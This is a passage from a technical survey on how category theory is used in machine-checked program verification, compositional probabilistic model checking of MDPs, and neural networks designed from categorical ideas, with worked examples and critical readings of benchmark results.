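This work took about seven person-months and 18,300 lines of Rocq on top of CompCertO. The key result about injp took 3,700 lines, while the examples took 10,400, more than half the total. Zhang and colleagues expect that automation would reduce this effort. Their theorem does not yet imply CompCert's original guarantee about the behaviour of whole programs. A user must also trust the mathematical models of C and assembly, the specifications, and the steps that turn assembly into machine code.

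### Refinement in three dimensions

*Unifying Compositional Verification and Certified Compilation with a Three-Dimensional Refinement Algebra* (Yu Zhang, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) builds a more general framework on CompCertO. An interface is now a list of questions, each with its own set of possible answers. A component from E to F answers the questions in F by asking questions in E, and its meaning is the set of all exchanges it can take part in. These components form a category, with composition written ⊙. In L₁ ⊙ L₂, L₂ answers the questions that L₁ asks, and an outside observer cannot see these questions.

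Their main example is a queue in two C files. The file rb.c contains a buffer with N slots and two counters, c1 and c2. The function inc1 returns c1 and then increases it by one, going back to 0 when it reaches N, and inc2 does the same with c2. The functions get and set read and write a slot. The other file, bq.c, uses these functions to add a value v at the back of the queue and to remove one from the front:

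enq(v) = set(inc2(), v)

deq() = get(inc1()).

With N = 3, a typical sequence of calls is

| Call | Slots 0, 1, 2 | c1 | c2 | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | –, –, – | 0 | 0 | empty |
| enq(a) | a, –, – | 0 | 1 | a |
| enq(b) | a, b, – | 0 | 2 | a, b |
| deq(), returns a | a, b, – | 1 | 2 | b |
| enq(c) | a, b, c | 1 | 0 | b, c |
| enq(d) | d, b, c | 1 | 1 | b, c, d |

A programmer who uses the queue cares only about the last column. Let Q be the specification of the queue as a list, and let R be the specification of rb.c in terms of slots and counters. Let B be the specification of bq.c, which describes only the calls that bq.c makes. For instance, on enq(v), bq.c calls inc2, receives a number i, and then calls set(i, v). The aim is to prove that the linked assembly code implements Q.

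The horizontal dimension joins components. If B ≤ B′ and R ≤ R′, then B ⊙ R ≤ B′ ⊙ R′, provided that both proofs use the same convention at the boundary between the components.

The vertical dimension connects levels of detail. To prove Q ≤ B ⊙ R, one relates each list to the buffers and counters that represent it, then checks that enq and deq preserve this relation. The list contains the values in the slots from c1 up to, but not including, c2, wrapping around the end of the buffer if necessary. The relation cannot be a function from detailed states to lists, because c1 = c2 both when the queue is empty and when it is full.

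The spatial dimension joins separate parts of the state. The file bq.c never touches the buffer directly, so its proof should not have to mention the buffer. If L is a component and U a set of states, L @ U behaves like L but also carries a value from U, which only outside calls can change. A lens can restrict those calls to one field of the value. These lenses obey PutGet, GetPut and a third law, put(put(v, u₁), u₂) = put(v, u₂), so a second write replaces the first. For C programs, Zhang and colleagues prove a matching frame property: a file that works with a certain part of memory behaves the same when more memory is present, and leaves the extra memory unchanged.

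The whole proof then has five steps.

1. Q ≤ B ⊙ R, by relating lists to buffers and counters.
2. B ≤ C(bq.c) and R ≤ C(rb.c), where C(bq.c) is the behaviour of the C file. These proofs are specific to the two files.
3. C(bq.c) ≤ Asm(bq.s) and C(rb.c) ≤ Asm(rb.s), by the correctness of the compiler.
4. Composing steps 2 and 3 vertically, and then joining the two files horizontally, gives B ⊙ R ≤ Asm(bq.s) ⊙ Asm(rb.s).
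5. Asm(bq.s) ⊙ Asm(rb.s) ≤ Asm(bq.s + rb.s), by a theorem about linking.

Together these give Q ≤ Asm(bq.s + rb.s). Each ≤ holds relative to conventions that translate a question such as enq(v) into a C function call, and that call into registers and memory. Rocq checks that the conventions match wherever two proofs are combined.

Because a component has only one possible response in each situation, Q ≤ L means that L responds as Q does in every situation that Q covers. In other situations L may do anything. Q does not cover deq on an empty queue, and it must not cover enq on a full one either. If we call enq(e) after the last row of the table, the code writes e into slot 1 and destroys b, so the next deq returns e. The specification printed in the paper does not exclude enq on a full queue, so step 1 is false as printed. Rocq would have rejected the proof, so the machine-checked specification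 presumably does exclude it. The Rocq files are needed to know exactly what the theorem guarantees.

The framework takes about 5,450 lines of Rocq, in addition to about 219,000 for CompCertO. The queue example takes another 4,178 lines of Rocq for about a dozen lines of C. Later proofs can reuse the framework, but the example shows how much work each program still needs.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case where the algebra seems to have saved work. In 2015, Ronghui Gu and colleagues published a method for verifying a large system as a stack of layers. The method required a modified version of CompCert, and the proof that layers compose was long and hard to divide into parts. The new framework yields a comparable theory in 929 lines without changing the compiler, and the composition rule has a one-line proof.

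The framework can also describe interactions between whole programs. In another example, an assembly program prints a coded message, a C program decodes it, and both use the same C library. Zhang and colleagues prove that sending the first program's output to the second prints "hello, world!". They know of no earlier framework that could handle this example. However, their model has no concurrency, so it can only approximate how an operating system runs the two programs. It also assumes that a program never runs out of memory.

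The framework resembles the double categories that Libkind and Myers use for open systems, with components and conventions as the two kinds of arrow and refinement proofs as the squares. But vertical composition of conventions is not always associative, so conventions do not strictly form a category. Zhang and colleagues have a counterexample, though associativity holds in most of the practical cases they have met. The rules for joining proofs still hold, and Rocq checks them directly for this model, without a general library of category theory.

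### Iris and RustBelt

The threads of a concurrent program share memory, so one thread can corrupt data that another is using. Ralf Jung, Lars Birkedal, Derek Dreyer and colleagues have developed Iris, a logic for reasoning about such programs, in Rocq since 2015. One of its main tools is the invariant, a statement about shared memory that a thread may assume before an indivisible step and must make true again by the end of the step. For a lock that protects a bank account, the invariant could be "either some thread holds the lock, or the balance is not negative".

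Invariants can mention other invariants, for instance if the protected data includes another lock. This makes the meaning of a statement circular. Whether a statement is true depends on the resources a thread has, the resources include a table of the current invariants, and the table contains statements. In simplified form, the collection X of all statements would have to satisfy

X ≅ (Table(X) → {true, false}),

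where ≅ means that the elements on the two sides correspond one to one. No ordinary set satisfies this. There are at least as many tables as statements, since every statement gives a table with one entry, and by Cantor's theorem there are always more true-or-false functions on tables than there are tables.

Iris avoids the contradiction by counting program steps. Two statements are close if they agree for many steps, which defines a distance between statements. A thread can use the contents of an invariant only after one more step, so if two approximations to X agree for n steps, the right-hand sides of the equation agree for n + 1.

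An equation between numbers shows how this helps. The right-hand side of x = 1 + x/2 halves the distance between any two numbers, so if we start from 0 and apply it repeatedly, we get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach the only solution, 2. Pierre America and Jan Rutten proved a similar theorem in 1989 for equations whose unknown is a space, and Birkedal and colleagues later gave it a general categorical form. We start from a space with a single point, apply the right-hand side repeatedly and take a limit. The right-hand side must be a functor because the limit requires maps between successive approximations as well as the approximations themselves.

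The categorical structure is part of the checked development. The Rocq files define functors on these spaces, require a proof of the identity and composition laws for each, and construct the solution of the equation. People who use Iris to verify a program rarely see any of this, but they do see the symbol ▷, read "later", which marks statements that hold after one more step.

Iris comes with a theorem that a program proved safe in Iris never reaches an undefined operation, such as reading memory it has already released. The theorem's conclusion refers only to the execution rules of the programming language, so a user has to trust Rocq, those rules and the specification, but not the spaces or the functors. The basic theorem does not guarantee that a program finishes.

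RustBelt, which Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Robbert Krebbers and Dreyer published in 2018, applies Iris to the programming language Rust. Rust's type system rules out memory errors and data races, but many Rust libraries contain code marked "unsafe", which the compiler does not fully check. RustBelt interprets every type as an Iris statement about memory and proves every typing rule as a lemma about these statements. An unsafe library is acceptable if its functions satisfy the statements for their declared types. Any well-typed program that uses only such libraries is safe.

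The project verified several widely used libraries, including locks and reference counters. It also found an error in Rust's standard library that let threads share access to locked data in cases where this could cause a data race. The proofs concern a small language that models the core of Rust, and the researchers translated the library code into it by hand. The guarantee therefore holds for a Rust program only if the translation is faithful and the Rust compiler is correct.

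### Interaction trees and Vellvm

Rocq accepts only functions that terminate, so a Rocq function cannot directly represent a server that runs forever. Li-yao Xia, Steve Zdancewic and colleagues introduced interaction trees in 2020 to represent such programs. Each node of a tree returns a result, takes a silent step, or sends the environment a request and continues with a subtree that depends on the response. Trees can be infinite, so a program that loops forever is a tree with infinitely many silent steps.

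Interaction trees form a monad, whose laws let a verifier regroup the steps of a program. There is also an operation for loops. Suppose the body f of a loop takes a state and returns either a new state, which means "go round again", or a final result. Then iter(f) repeats f until it gets a result, and

iter(f) = [iter(f), return] ∘ f.

The bracket means "given a new state, run the loop again; given a final result, return it". A further law covers nested loops, where f can return a new state for the inner loop, a new state for the outer loop, or a result. Under this law, iter(iter(f)) equals a single loop that treats both kinds of new state alike. Equality here means the trees agree when we ignore finite runs of silent steps.

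These laws come from the categorical theory of iteration. The Rocq library for interaction trees defines categories explicitly and proves that programs represented as trees satisfy the laws. Xia and colleagues used the laws to verify a compiler from a small language with loops to a simple assembly language. The proof is an ordinary induction on the source program, even though the theorem covers programs that never terminate, because infinite behaviour is handled in the proofs of the laws.

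Vellvm applies the method to the intermediate language of LLVM, the software on which many compilers for C, Rust and Swift depend. It represents operations such as reading memory as questions, and separate interpreters handle different kinds of question. The developers can run the model on test programs and compare the results with LLVM's. They have also verified optimisations against the model, but they have not verified LLVM itself. LLVM's official description is in English, so no proof can establish that the model matches it.

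Isabelle also has a version of interaction trees. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) uses it to prove that four numerical algorithms terminate with correct results and to generate executable code from the verified definitions. The user writes ordinary-looking programs and states what must hold before and after each one. The work also required adding more general versions of higher-order derivatives and Taylor's formula to Isabelle's libraries, and the laws for loops do not help with that.

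Yu Zhang and colleagues say they did not use interaction trees for their framework partly because a tree describes the requests a program makes but not those it receives, and modelling the queue requires both. Equivalent trees can also differ in their silent steps, so Rocq does not treat them as literally equal, which can make replacing one with the other slower and less reliable. In the refinement algebra, components with the same external behaviour are equal.

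### SSProve

Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure by comparing two games. In one, an attacker interacts with the real scheme. In the other, it interacts with an ideal version that reveals nothing useful. The attacker tries to tell which game it is playing, and its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "real" in the two games. SSProve, which Carmine Abate, Philipp Haselwarter and colleagues presented in 2021, checks such proofs in Rocq.

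SSProve builds games from packages, which use the functions of one interface to provide those of another. Suppose the scheme P uses a building block that has a real version G₀ and an ideal version G₁. An attacker A on the scheme runs as A ∘ (P ∘ G₀) or A ∘ (P ∘ G₁). By associativity, these are the same programs as (A ∘ P) ∘ G₀ and (A ∘ P) ∘ G₁, so

Adv(A; P ∘ G₀, P ∘ G₁) = Adv(A ∘ P; G₀, G₁).

An attack on the scheme is therefore also an attack on its building block, with the same advantage. If the scheme uses several building blocks, one replaces them one at a time and adds up the advantages. If an attacker's advantage is at most 0.001 against one block and 0.002 against the other, it is at most 0.003 against the scheme.

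This work uses category theory in two places. The packages obey the laws for sequential and parallel composition, and the checked development includes these laws. The logic for comparing two probabilistic programs is based on relative monads, a generalisation of monads that the Rocq files also define.

The final theorem depends on the security of the building blocks, which usually rests on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. SSProve also does not bound an attacker's running time, so a reader must check separately that A ∘ P is not much slower than A, since a bound for fast attackers does not apply to slow ones. The proof covers the scheme as an algorithm, so an implementation could still leak a key through the time it takes to run.

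### Machine-checked automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation is the part of this work closest to neural networks. *TorchLean* (2026) contains a proof in Lean that backpropagation computes the correct derivative for every well-typed computation graph, a diagram of the operations in a network and the values that pass between them. The proof has two stages. The first relates the forward and backward procedures described earlier, applied to a small change dx in the input and a correction v to the output. It establishes

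forward(dx) · v = dx · backward(v),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For the earlier one-weight network, with w = 2 and x = 3, the forward procedure turns (dw, dx) into 3dw + 2dx, and the backward procedure turns v into (3v, 2v). Both sides are then 3v·dw + 2v·dx.

This stage uses only algebra. The second stage shows that the procedures compute derivatives in the sense of real analysis. *TorchLean* states the result for the same graph that the software executes, rather than for a separate model of it. Like the earlier proofs on paper, the theorem does not cover rounding errors. The proof follows the order of operations in the graph. The lens formula for backward maps describes the same calculation, but the two-stage proof does not depend on it.

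De Vilhena and Pottier (2023), in *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-by-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library*, verify a library with a different design, which differentiates the operations it observes while running the user's program. They work in Rocq with a logic built on Iris, so their proof indirectly uses the categorical construction inside Iris. IsaGrad is a University of Edinburgh project to verify automatic differentiation in Isabelle, with programs that modify memory. Its developers presented it in 2026 as work in progress and describe it in terms of computation graphs, not categories.

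### Whether the proofs need category theory

Advocates have good reason to count these projects as category theory's clearest success in verification. The theorems are machine-checked, several apply to programs in realistic languages, and other researchers have built on the results. Category theory is also part of tools that people use for other purposes, whereas in the earlier examples it mostly described systems or restated known rules.

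Sceptics can reply that the same proofs could do without category theory. This is always true in principle, because every categorical definition can be replaced with the statements about sets and functions that it abbreviates. Iris also has a practical alternative, which Aquinas Hobor, Robert Dockins and Andrew Appel published in 2010. It solves the same kind of circular equation by building the approximations with ordinary recursion. The rules for simulation conventions are rules about relations, and the refinement algebra works even though its conventions do not always compose associatively. The verification of the seL4 kernel did not need machinery of this kind either.

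The reply is weaker as an account of how people find proofs. With the general theorem about equations between spaces, the designers of Iris know what to check when they add a new kind of resource, so they do not have to construct a solution again each time. The laws of iteration likewise provided a tested list of facts to prove about loops in interaction trees. The benefit is smaller for SSProve, since its central step needs only associativity, which a cryptographer could state and prove without knowing any category theory.

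How much effort category theory saves is unclear, because none of these projects wrote the same proof with and without it. The 929-line theory of layers comes closest to a comparison, but it also benefited from ten more years of research and from CompCertO, so the algebra is not the only reason it is short.

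## Benchmarks of compositional model checking

Computing time is easier to measure than human effort, and in model checking, researchers have timed a method derived from category theory against standard tools. A model checker is a program that explores a model's states to decide whether the model satisfies a specification. It needs no proof from the user, but it usually has to store the states, which may not fit in memory if the model is large.

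### Processes with entrances and exits

The models here are Markov decision processes. Each has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state *s* and every action *a* available in *s*, a probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) of moving to each state *s*′. A scheduler is a rule that picks the actions. Model checkers compute, for example, the highest probability of reaching a given state under any scheduler. This probability measures how well the best controller can do if the state is a goal, or how much harm the worst attacker can do if it is a failure.

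*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) adds entrances and exits to Markov decision processes so that they can be the boxes of a string diagram. A ; B connects exits of A to entrances of B, and A ⊕ B places A and B side by side without connecting them. Wires can run in both directions, so an execution may leave A for B and later return.

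Only one component in these diagrams is active at a time, so the diagrams describe tasks that follow one another. The safety rules of Capucci and Myers instead cover components that run simultaneously, like the thermostat and the room. Watanabe and colleagues leave out simultaneous components and expect that including them would require much more information about each part.

The aim is a functor S that assigns a solution to each process, so that

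S(A ; B) = S(A) ; S(B) and S(A ⊕ B) = S(A) ⊕ S(B).

The obvious solution to record is the best expected reward, but that is too little information to compose.

### A chain of identical rooms

Suppose a robot passes through a chain of identical rooms. In each room it can work carefully, which earns a reward of 1 and gets it to the room's exit with probability 0.9, or boldly, which earns 3 and gets it to the exit with probability 0.5. If it doesn't reach the exit, it breaks down. Rewards count only if it reaches the end of the chain.

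For each scheduler we record a pair (p, r), where p is the probability of reaching the exit and r is the expected reward, with failed trips counting as zero. Careful work gives (0.9, 0.9) and bold work gives (0.5, 1.5). Pairs compose by the rule

(p, r) ; (p′, r′) = (pp′, pr′ + rp′),

which is also how forward-mode differentiation multiplies its pairs. With several entrances and exits, the numbers become matrices. The algorithm then runs as follows.

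1. Solve one room. The result is the set containing (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 1.5).
2. Compose this set with itself to get two rooms. The possible pairs are (0.81, 1.62), (0.45, 1.8) and (0.25, 1.5). Drop the last, because another pair is better in both numbers and so will be at least as good whatever follows.
3. Compose the result with itself to get four rooms. The pair (0.66, 2.62), from careful work throughout, is now better than all the others in both numbers, so keep only that.
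4. Compose once more to get eight rooms. The result is (0.43, 3.44).

Bold work is best for a single room, so someone who kept only the best reward for one room would choose bold work in every room. Over eight rooms, they would expect a reward of about 0.09 instead of 3.44.

The algorithm solved the room only once, and each doubling of the chain took one more composition. This would still be true if the room had thousands of states. If all eight rooms were different, the algorithm would have to solve each one and compose seven times.

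Loops need more care. Suppose a room has an exit on the right and another exit whose wire leads back to the entrance. If a scheduler reaches them with probabilities p and q, the robot eventually leaves on the right with probability

p + qp + q²p + … = p/(1 − q).

A scheduler with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 gives 0.625, while one with p = 0.2 and q = 0.7 gives 0.667. The second scheduler is less likely to reach the right-hand exit in one attempt but more likely to reach it once the loop is in place, so the algorithm must keep both until the wiring is known. The formula also assumes that the robot behaves the same way on every round, so the composition theorem covers only schedulers without memory. These are enough to achieve the best expected reward if the whole process is certain to end under every scheduler.

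Components without loops can still form a loop when the wires between them run in both directions. To handle this, Watanabe and colleagues define composition and loops for one-way processes, then use a standard categorical construction to extend both the processes and the solution functor to the two-way case.

### The 2023 experiments

Watanabe and colleagues implemented the algorithm in Python and compared it with PRISM, an established model checker, on three families of models they designed. Patrol has tasks inside rooms, floors, buildings and a neighbourhood. Wholesale has four layers, and each item in the bottom layer has 5,000 states. In Packets, 50 batches of 100 packets are sent over an unreliable connection.

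Their program can also "freeze" part of a diagram, which means handing it to PRISM as a single component. They ran six models with different amounts of freezing and a limit of 20 minutes:

| Model | States | No freezing | Some freezing | PRISM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets1–4 | 250,000 | timeout | 1–3 s | 56–65 s |
| Patrol5 | 100 million | 22 s | 22 s | timeout |
| Wholesale5 | 50 million | timeout | 14 s | timeout |

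Without freezing, the compositional method failed on five of the six models, including four that PRISM solved in about a minute. The lower layer of Packets has no clear division into parts, so splitting it into individual states only added work. The right amount of freezing is not known in advance, but Watanabe and colleagues suggest freezing about half the layers. A frozen part must have a single exit.

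The other eight models have between 100 million and a billion states, and the program solved each of them in 6 to 130 seconds. There is no comparison with PRISM for these, because the translations into PRISM's language became too large. Instead, Watanabe and colleagues gave different names to some of the identical components, so that the program solved them again. With twice as many names, the running time doubled. In the most extreme version it rose about fourfold for Patrol and, in most cases, threefold for Wholesale. (The paper gives the increase in names as threefold for Patrol and fourfold for Wholesale, which it has probably swapped.)

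This is good evidence that the running time depends more on the number of distinct parts than on the number of states. It is weaker evidence of a general advantage over PRISM, since the method's inventors chose models with many repeated parts and PRISM received no information about which parts were copies.

### Approximate solutions

A component with many states can have an enormous number of schedulers worth keeping. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) therefore approximates the set of these schedulers. It computes probabilities of reaching an exit instead of rewards.

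Suppose a component has two exits, and one scheduler reaches them with probabilities (0.2, 0.7) and another with (0.6, 0.2). If the rest of the system succeeds with probability 0.8 from the upper exit and 0.3 from the lower one, the schedulers succeed with probabilities

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37 and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

If 0.2 and 0.7 replace 0.8 and 0.3, the results are 0.53 and 0.26, so the other scheduler is better. A scheduler is worth keeping if no alternative is at least as good at every exit and better at one. The probabilities these schedulers achieve form a Pareto curve.

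To approximate the curve, the algorithm picks a pair of weights, such as 0.8 and 0.3, and finds the best scheduler for them. This yields a point that some scheduler achieves and a line that no scheduler can cross. After several choices of weights, the points give a lower bound on the curve and the lines give an upper bound. The algorithm then replaces the component with a tiny process that has one action for each corner of a bound, composes these processes, and repeats. The resulting bounds on the whole system are sound.

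These bounds may not be tight, however. In a one-way chain, the error of A ; B is at most the number of exits of A times the error of A, plus the error of B, plus any error the algorithm adds when it simplifies the result. With loops there is no useful general limit. Suppose a component returns to its start with probability 0.99, and its probability of reaching the goal on each round is between 0.001 and 0.009. Dividing by 1 − 0.99 gives an overall probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so an error of 0.008 grows to 0.8. Errors can also vanish, for instance if the best scheduler never enters the badly approximated room.

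The experiments compare this method with Storm, another established model checker, applied to the whole model. The limits were 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The tolerance in the table is the error allowed at each approximation step, not in the final result.

| Model | States | Storm | Parts, tolerance 0.01 | Parts, tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 10 large rooms | 110,000 | 1 s | 10 s | 22 s |
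| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 11 s | 22 s |
| One-way grid, 250 × 250 large rooms | 660 million | out of memory | 58 s | 141 s |
| Chain of 500 dice games | 4.9 million | 188 s | 3 s | 198 s |
| Two-way grid, 200 × 200 small rooms | 3.4 million | 145 s | timeout | timeout |

The method took no longer to solve a chain of 4,000 large rooms than a chain of 10. But Storm was faster on short chains, and for 500 dice games the method's advantage disappeared at the stricter tolerance. The method failed on every two-way grid in the results. Watanabe and colleagues explain that components with more than three exits are difficult because each additional exit adds a dimension to the Pareto curve. They say the method scales to billions of states, though the largest model it solved in the published results has 660 million.

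For the chain of 4,000 rooms, the reported error is below 10⁻¹³⁰. The program uses ordinary double-precision numbers, so a nonzero error this small almost certainly means that the probability of crossing the chain is extremely small too. A bound that close to zero would be useful if reaching the end of the chain were a failure, but it helps little in finding a good route. At the looser tolerance, the largest dice grid had an error of 1, so the bounds gave no information.

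### Caching and recurring goals

Computing the whole curve is wasteful if the rest of the system needs only a small part of it. In *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) instead start from the goal, giving it the value 1 and all other exits the value 0. They solve each component with these values as weights and pass the results back along the wires. They repeat this until the values change little and an upper bound confirms that they are close enough.

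Copies of a component usually receive different weights, so the algorithm cannot simply reuse an old answer. But it can often bound the new one. In the example above, suppose 0.54 is the best possible result for weights 0.8 and 0.3, and another copy receives weights 0.75 and 0.3. The old scheduler achieves

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.51.

For any scheduler with exit probabilities x and y, we know that 0.8x + 0.3y ≤ 0.54 and x + y ≤ 1. Adding 0.9 times the first inequality to 0.03 times the second gives

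0.75x + 0.3y ≤ 0.516.

The answer therefore lies between 0.51 and 0.516, and if that is precise enough, the algorithm need not solve the component again.

If the algorithm stops, its result is within the requested error, but Watanabe and colleagues have not proved that it always stops. Proofs of termination usually rely on first removing groups of states in which a scheduler can keep the process forever. Joining two components can create such a group across their boundary, and analysing each component alone would miss it.

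*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends string diagrams to recurring goals, such as "with probability 1, the robot keeps returning to its charger forever". The paper gives one algorithm that solves the components and combines the solutions, and another that adapts the classical method to work within components where possible. For a finite process, whether such a goal is achievable depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, so there is no concern about loops amplifying numerical errors.

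### Limits of the benchmarks

All of these methods need someone to supply the string diagram. Watanabe and colleagues describe finding a suitable decomposition of a given process as an open problem. The benchmarks therefore measure the work of checking a well-divided model but exclude the work of dividing it.

None of the benchmarks uses a model learned from data, and compositional checking could lose much of its benefit on such models. If the transition probabilities of 1,000 similar rooms are estimated separately, the estimates will all differ slightly, and the algorithm can no longer treat the rooms as copies. Loops also amplify estimation errors. If each round of a loop reaches the goal with probability 0.009 and returns to the start with probability 0.99, the overall probability of reaching the goal is 0.9. Lowering the return probability to 0.98 reduces the overall probability to 0.45.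 Checking the model as a whole would not remove this sensitivity.

The guarantee applies to the process the user wrote down. It rests on pen-and-paper proofs and unverified prototype software, so it is weaker in this respect than the machine-checked theorems about compilers.

### Decomposition with and without categories

Category theory helped shape the 2023 algorithm. Watanabe and colleagues explain that the requirement for a functor guided their search for what to record about each component and led them to include probabilities as well as rewards. The equations for probabilities were already well known, but those for rewards seem to be new, and Watanabe and colleagues say they are not hard to prove once stated. They also say that the categorical laws for diagrams helped them settle on the right definition of an exit, though the laws are not directly needed for model checking.

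Watanabe and colleagues state that all the definitions, results and proofs in their work on Pareto curves are "without any use of category theory". They also tested exact Pareto curves, as a stand-in for the 2023 method, and these exceeded the time or memory limit on every model. A reader can therefore understand and check the version that scaled best without knowing category theory.

Running times alone cannot isolate the contribution of category theory, since a program that performs the same matrix calculations will be equally fast whether or not its author used category theory to design it. Running times could show whether string diagrams are better than other ways of dividing a process. A hierarchical method that Sebastian Junges and Matthijs Spaan published in 2022 also reuses results for similar components, but in practice each component can have only one exit. Watanabe and colleagues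 discuss this method but do not time it. Models with one exit per component would allow a direct comparison.

A test of category theory as a design method would compare how quickly and reliably researchers find a correct algorithm for a new kind of goal with and without it. The closest evidence is that the team behind the 2023 algorithm had already used the same approach in 2021 for parity games, two-player games used in verification. This suggests that the approach carries over between problems, but no other team tried to solve the same problems without it.

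## Experiments with neural networks designed with category theory

Researchers have tested categorical ideas in networks that imitate algorithms, in models of language, and in the code that runs attention. Most of these experiments measure accuracy or speed. It is often hard to tell whether a gain came from the categorical idea or from extra computation or information.

### Networks aligned with algorithms

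A graph neural network stores a list of numbers at every node of a graph. In each round, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a maximum, and updates its own numbers. Many classical algorithms work in a similar way. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest distances from a starting node by repeating the rule

d(u) ← min(d(u), min over neighbours v of d(v) + w(v, u)),

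where w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. Suppose one road leads from S to A (4 km), another from S to B (1 km), and a third from B to A (2 km). After one round, A has the distance 4 and B has the distance 1. In the next round, B sends A the value 1 + 2 = 3, which replaces the 4.

*Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) uses a single diagram of finite sets to describe both dynamic programming and graph neural networks. One map copies the inputs to the places that need them, a second combines them into messages, and a third delivers each message to an output. The Bellman–Ford algorithm forms messages by addition and takes their minimum at each output, while a graph neural network forms messages with a learned function and takes their sum or maximum. Dudzik and Veličković show this correspondence for particular cases, and Crescenzi notes that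 they do not give a full formal proof.

Some graph networks use the same messages to update the numbers on nodes and on edges. This doesn't fit the diagram, because its third map is a function and so cannot send a message to two places. Dudzik and Veličković therefore designed a new network with separate messages for the edges, one for each triple of nodes. They based the design on the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the distance between every pair of nodes by trying each third node as a stop on the way.

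They tested the design on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms. Networks train on small inputs and are tested on larger ones, typically 64 items after training on at most 16. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the larger inputs. Wide layers have 16 hidden units and narrow layers have 8.

| Algorithm | Pairs only, wide | With triples, narrow | With triples, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
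| Dijkstra | 59.6 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
| Maximum subarray | 8.3 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Insertion sort | 15.4 | 20.2 | 24.7 |
| Matrix chain order | 67.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Optimal search tree | 53.0 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 36.2 | 39.4 |

With equally wide layers, triples improved results on all six tasks. However, if the quoted errors are standard errors, only the gains for Dijkstra and insertion sort are more than twice their uncertainty. The result for Floyd–Warshall, the algorithm that inspired the design, rose only to 9 per cent.

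The network with triples has an additional message function, so it is larger at equal width. On a graph with 64 nodes, it sends 64³ = 262,144 triple messages, compared with 4,096 pair messages. The narrow version with triples partly controls for size. Its average lead over the wide network without triples is 1 point instead of 4, and about four fifths of that lead comes from insertion sort.

The experiment also doesn't test the diagram's rule. Testing a network that obeys the rule by giving nodes and edges separate pair messages, without triples, would show whether the rule itself matters. Dudzik and Veličković acknowledge that nothing stops a program from sending the same numbers to two places.

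The paper's best evidence is a second experiment with 27 algorithms and a stronger network. Accuracy rose from 35.0 to 39.1 per cent on tasks that require reasoning about edges, and from 35.4 to 36.3 per cent on the rest. The theory had predicted a gain on the edge tasks in particular.

Later work has improved on these results. Later in 2022, Borja Ibarz and colleagues, including Dudzik and Veličković, published *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*. Their model kept the triple messages and improved average performance on single tasks by more than 20 per cent, but it also changed the input representation and the training procedure. More recent gains have come from other sources. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports consistent improvements on CLRS from a better encoder with its own training objective. *Structured Progressive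 Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a language model to propose architectures, a direct alternative to designing them from theory.

The most relevant successor for verification is *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, by Gleb Rodionov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova. They force each node of the network to be in one of a few named states, and keep these states separate from continuous quantities such as distances. Their networks achieved perfect test scores on several algorithms. Because there are so few states, every possible transition can also be checked. For example, if a node's next state depends only on its own state and that of one selected neighbour, five states give 25 cases. They could therefore prove, without category theory, that the algorithms their trained networks had learned are correct on every input.

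It also required building in a lot of knowledge about each algorithm. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) uses a similar separation for sorting and examines how much of an algorithm a designer has to encode before a network executes it reliably. Matching the general shape of the computation is evidently not enough. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) studies networks that reproduce every intermediate step on small graphs and still fail on large ones. When features such as the number of neighbours change with the size of the graph, a wrong rule can fit all the small examples perfectly.

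*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that CLRS accepts only one solution, fixed by a chosen ordering of the nodes, so a network that finds a different path of the same length can get a lower score.

### Texts as circuits

In 2010 Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed a way to compute the meaning of a sentence from its grammar and the meanings of its words. In their method, a noun is a vector, and a transitive verb is a table of numbers with a row for each kind of subject and a column for each kind of object. Suppose the two kinds are "animal" and "food", so that "dog" is (1, 0) and "bone" is (0, 1). If the table for "eats" has 0.9 in the animal row and food column and 0 elsewhere, then "dog eats bone" has the value 0.9 and "bone eats dog" has the value 0. A model that only added the word vectors would give both sentences the same value. The method is a functor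 that maps grammatical derivations to linear maps.

Coecke's group at the company Quantinuum later extended the method from sentences to texts. Each person or thing in the text has its own wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of those involved. An example is the text "Alice walks north. Bob walks south. Bob follows Alice. Alice turns around." We can turn it into a circuit as follows.

1. Draw one wire for Alice and one for Bob.
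2. Put a "walks north" box on Alice's wire and a "walks south" box on Bob's.
3. Join the two wires with a "follows" box, which should give Bob's wire the direction on Alice's.
4. Put a "turns around" box on Alice's wire, which should reverse its direction.
5. To ask whether they are walking the same way, add a box that compares the wires. The answer here should be no.

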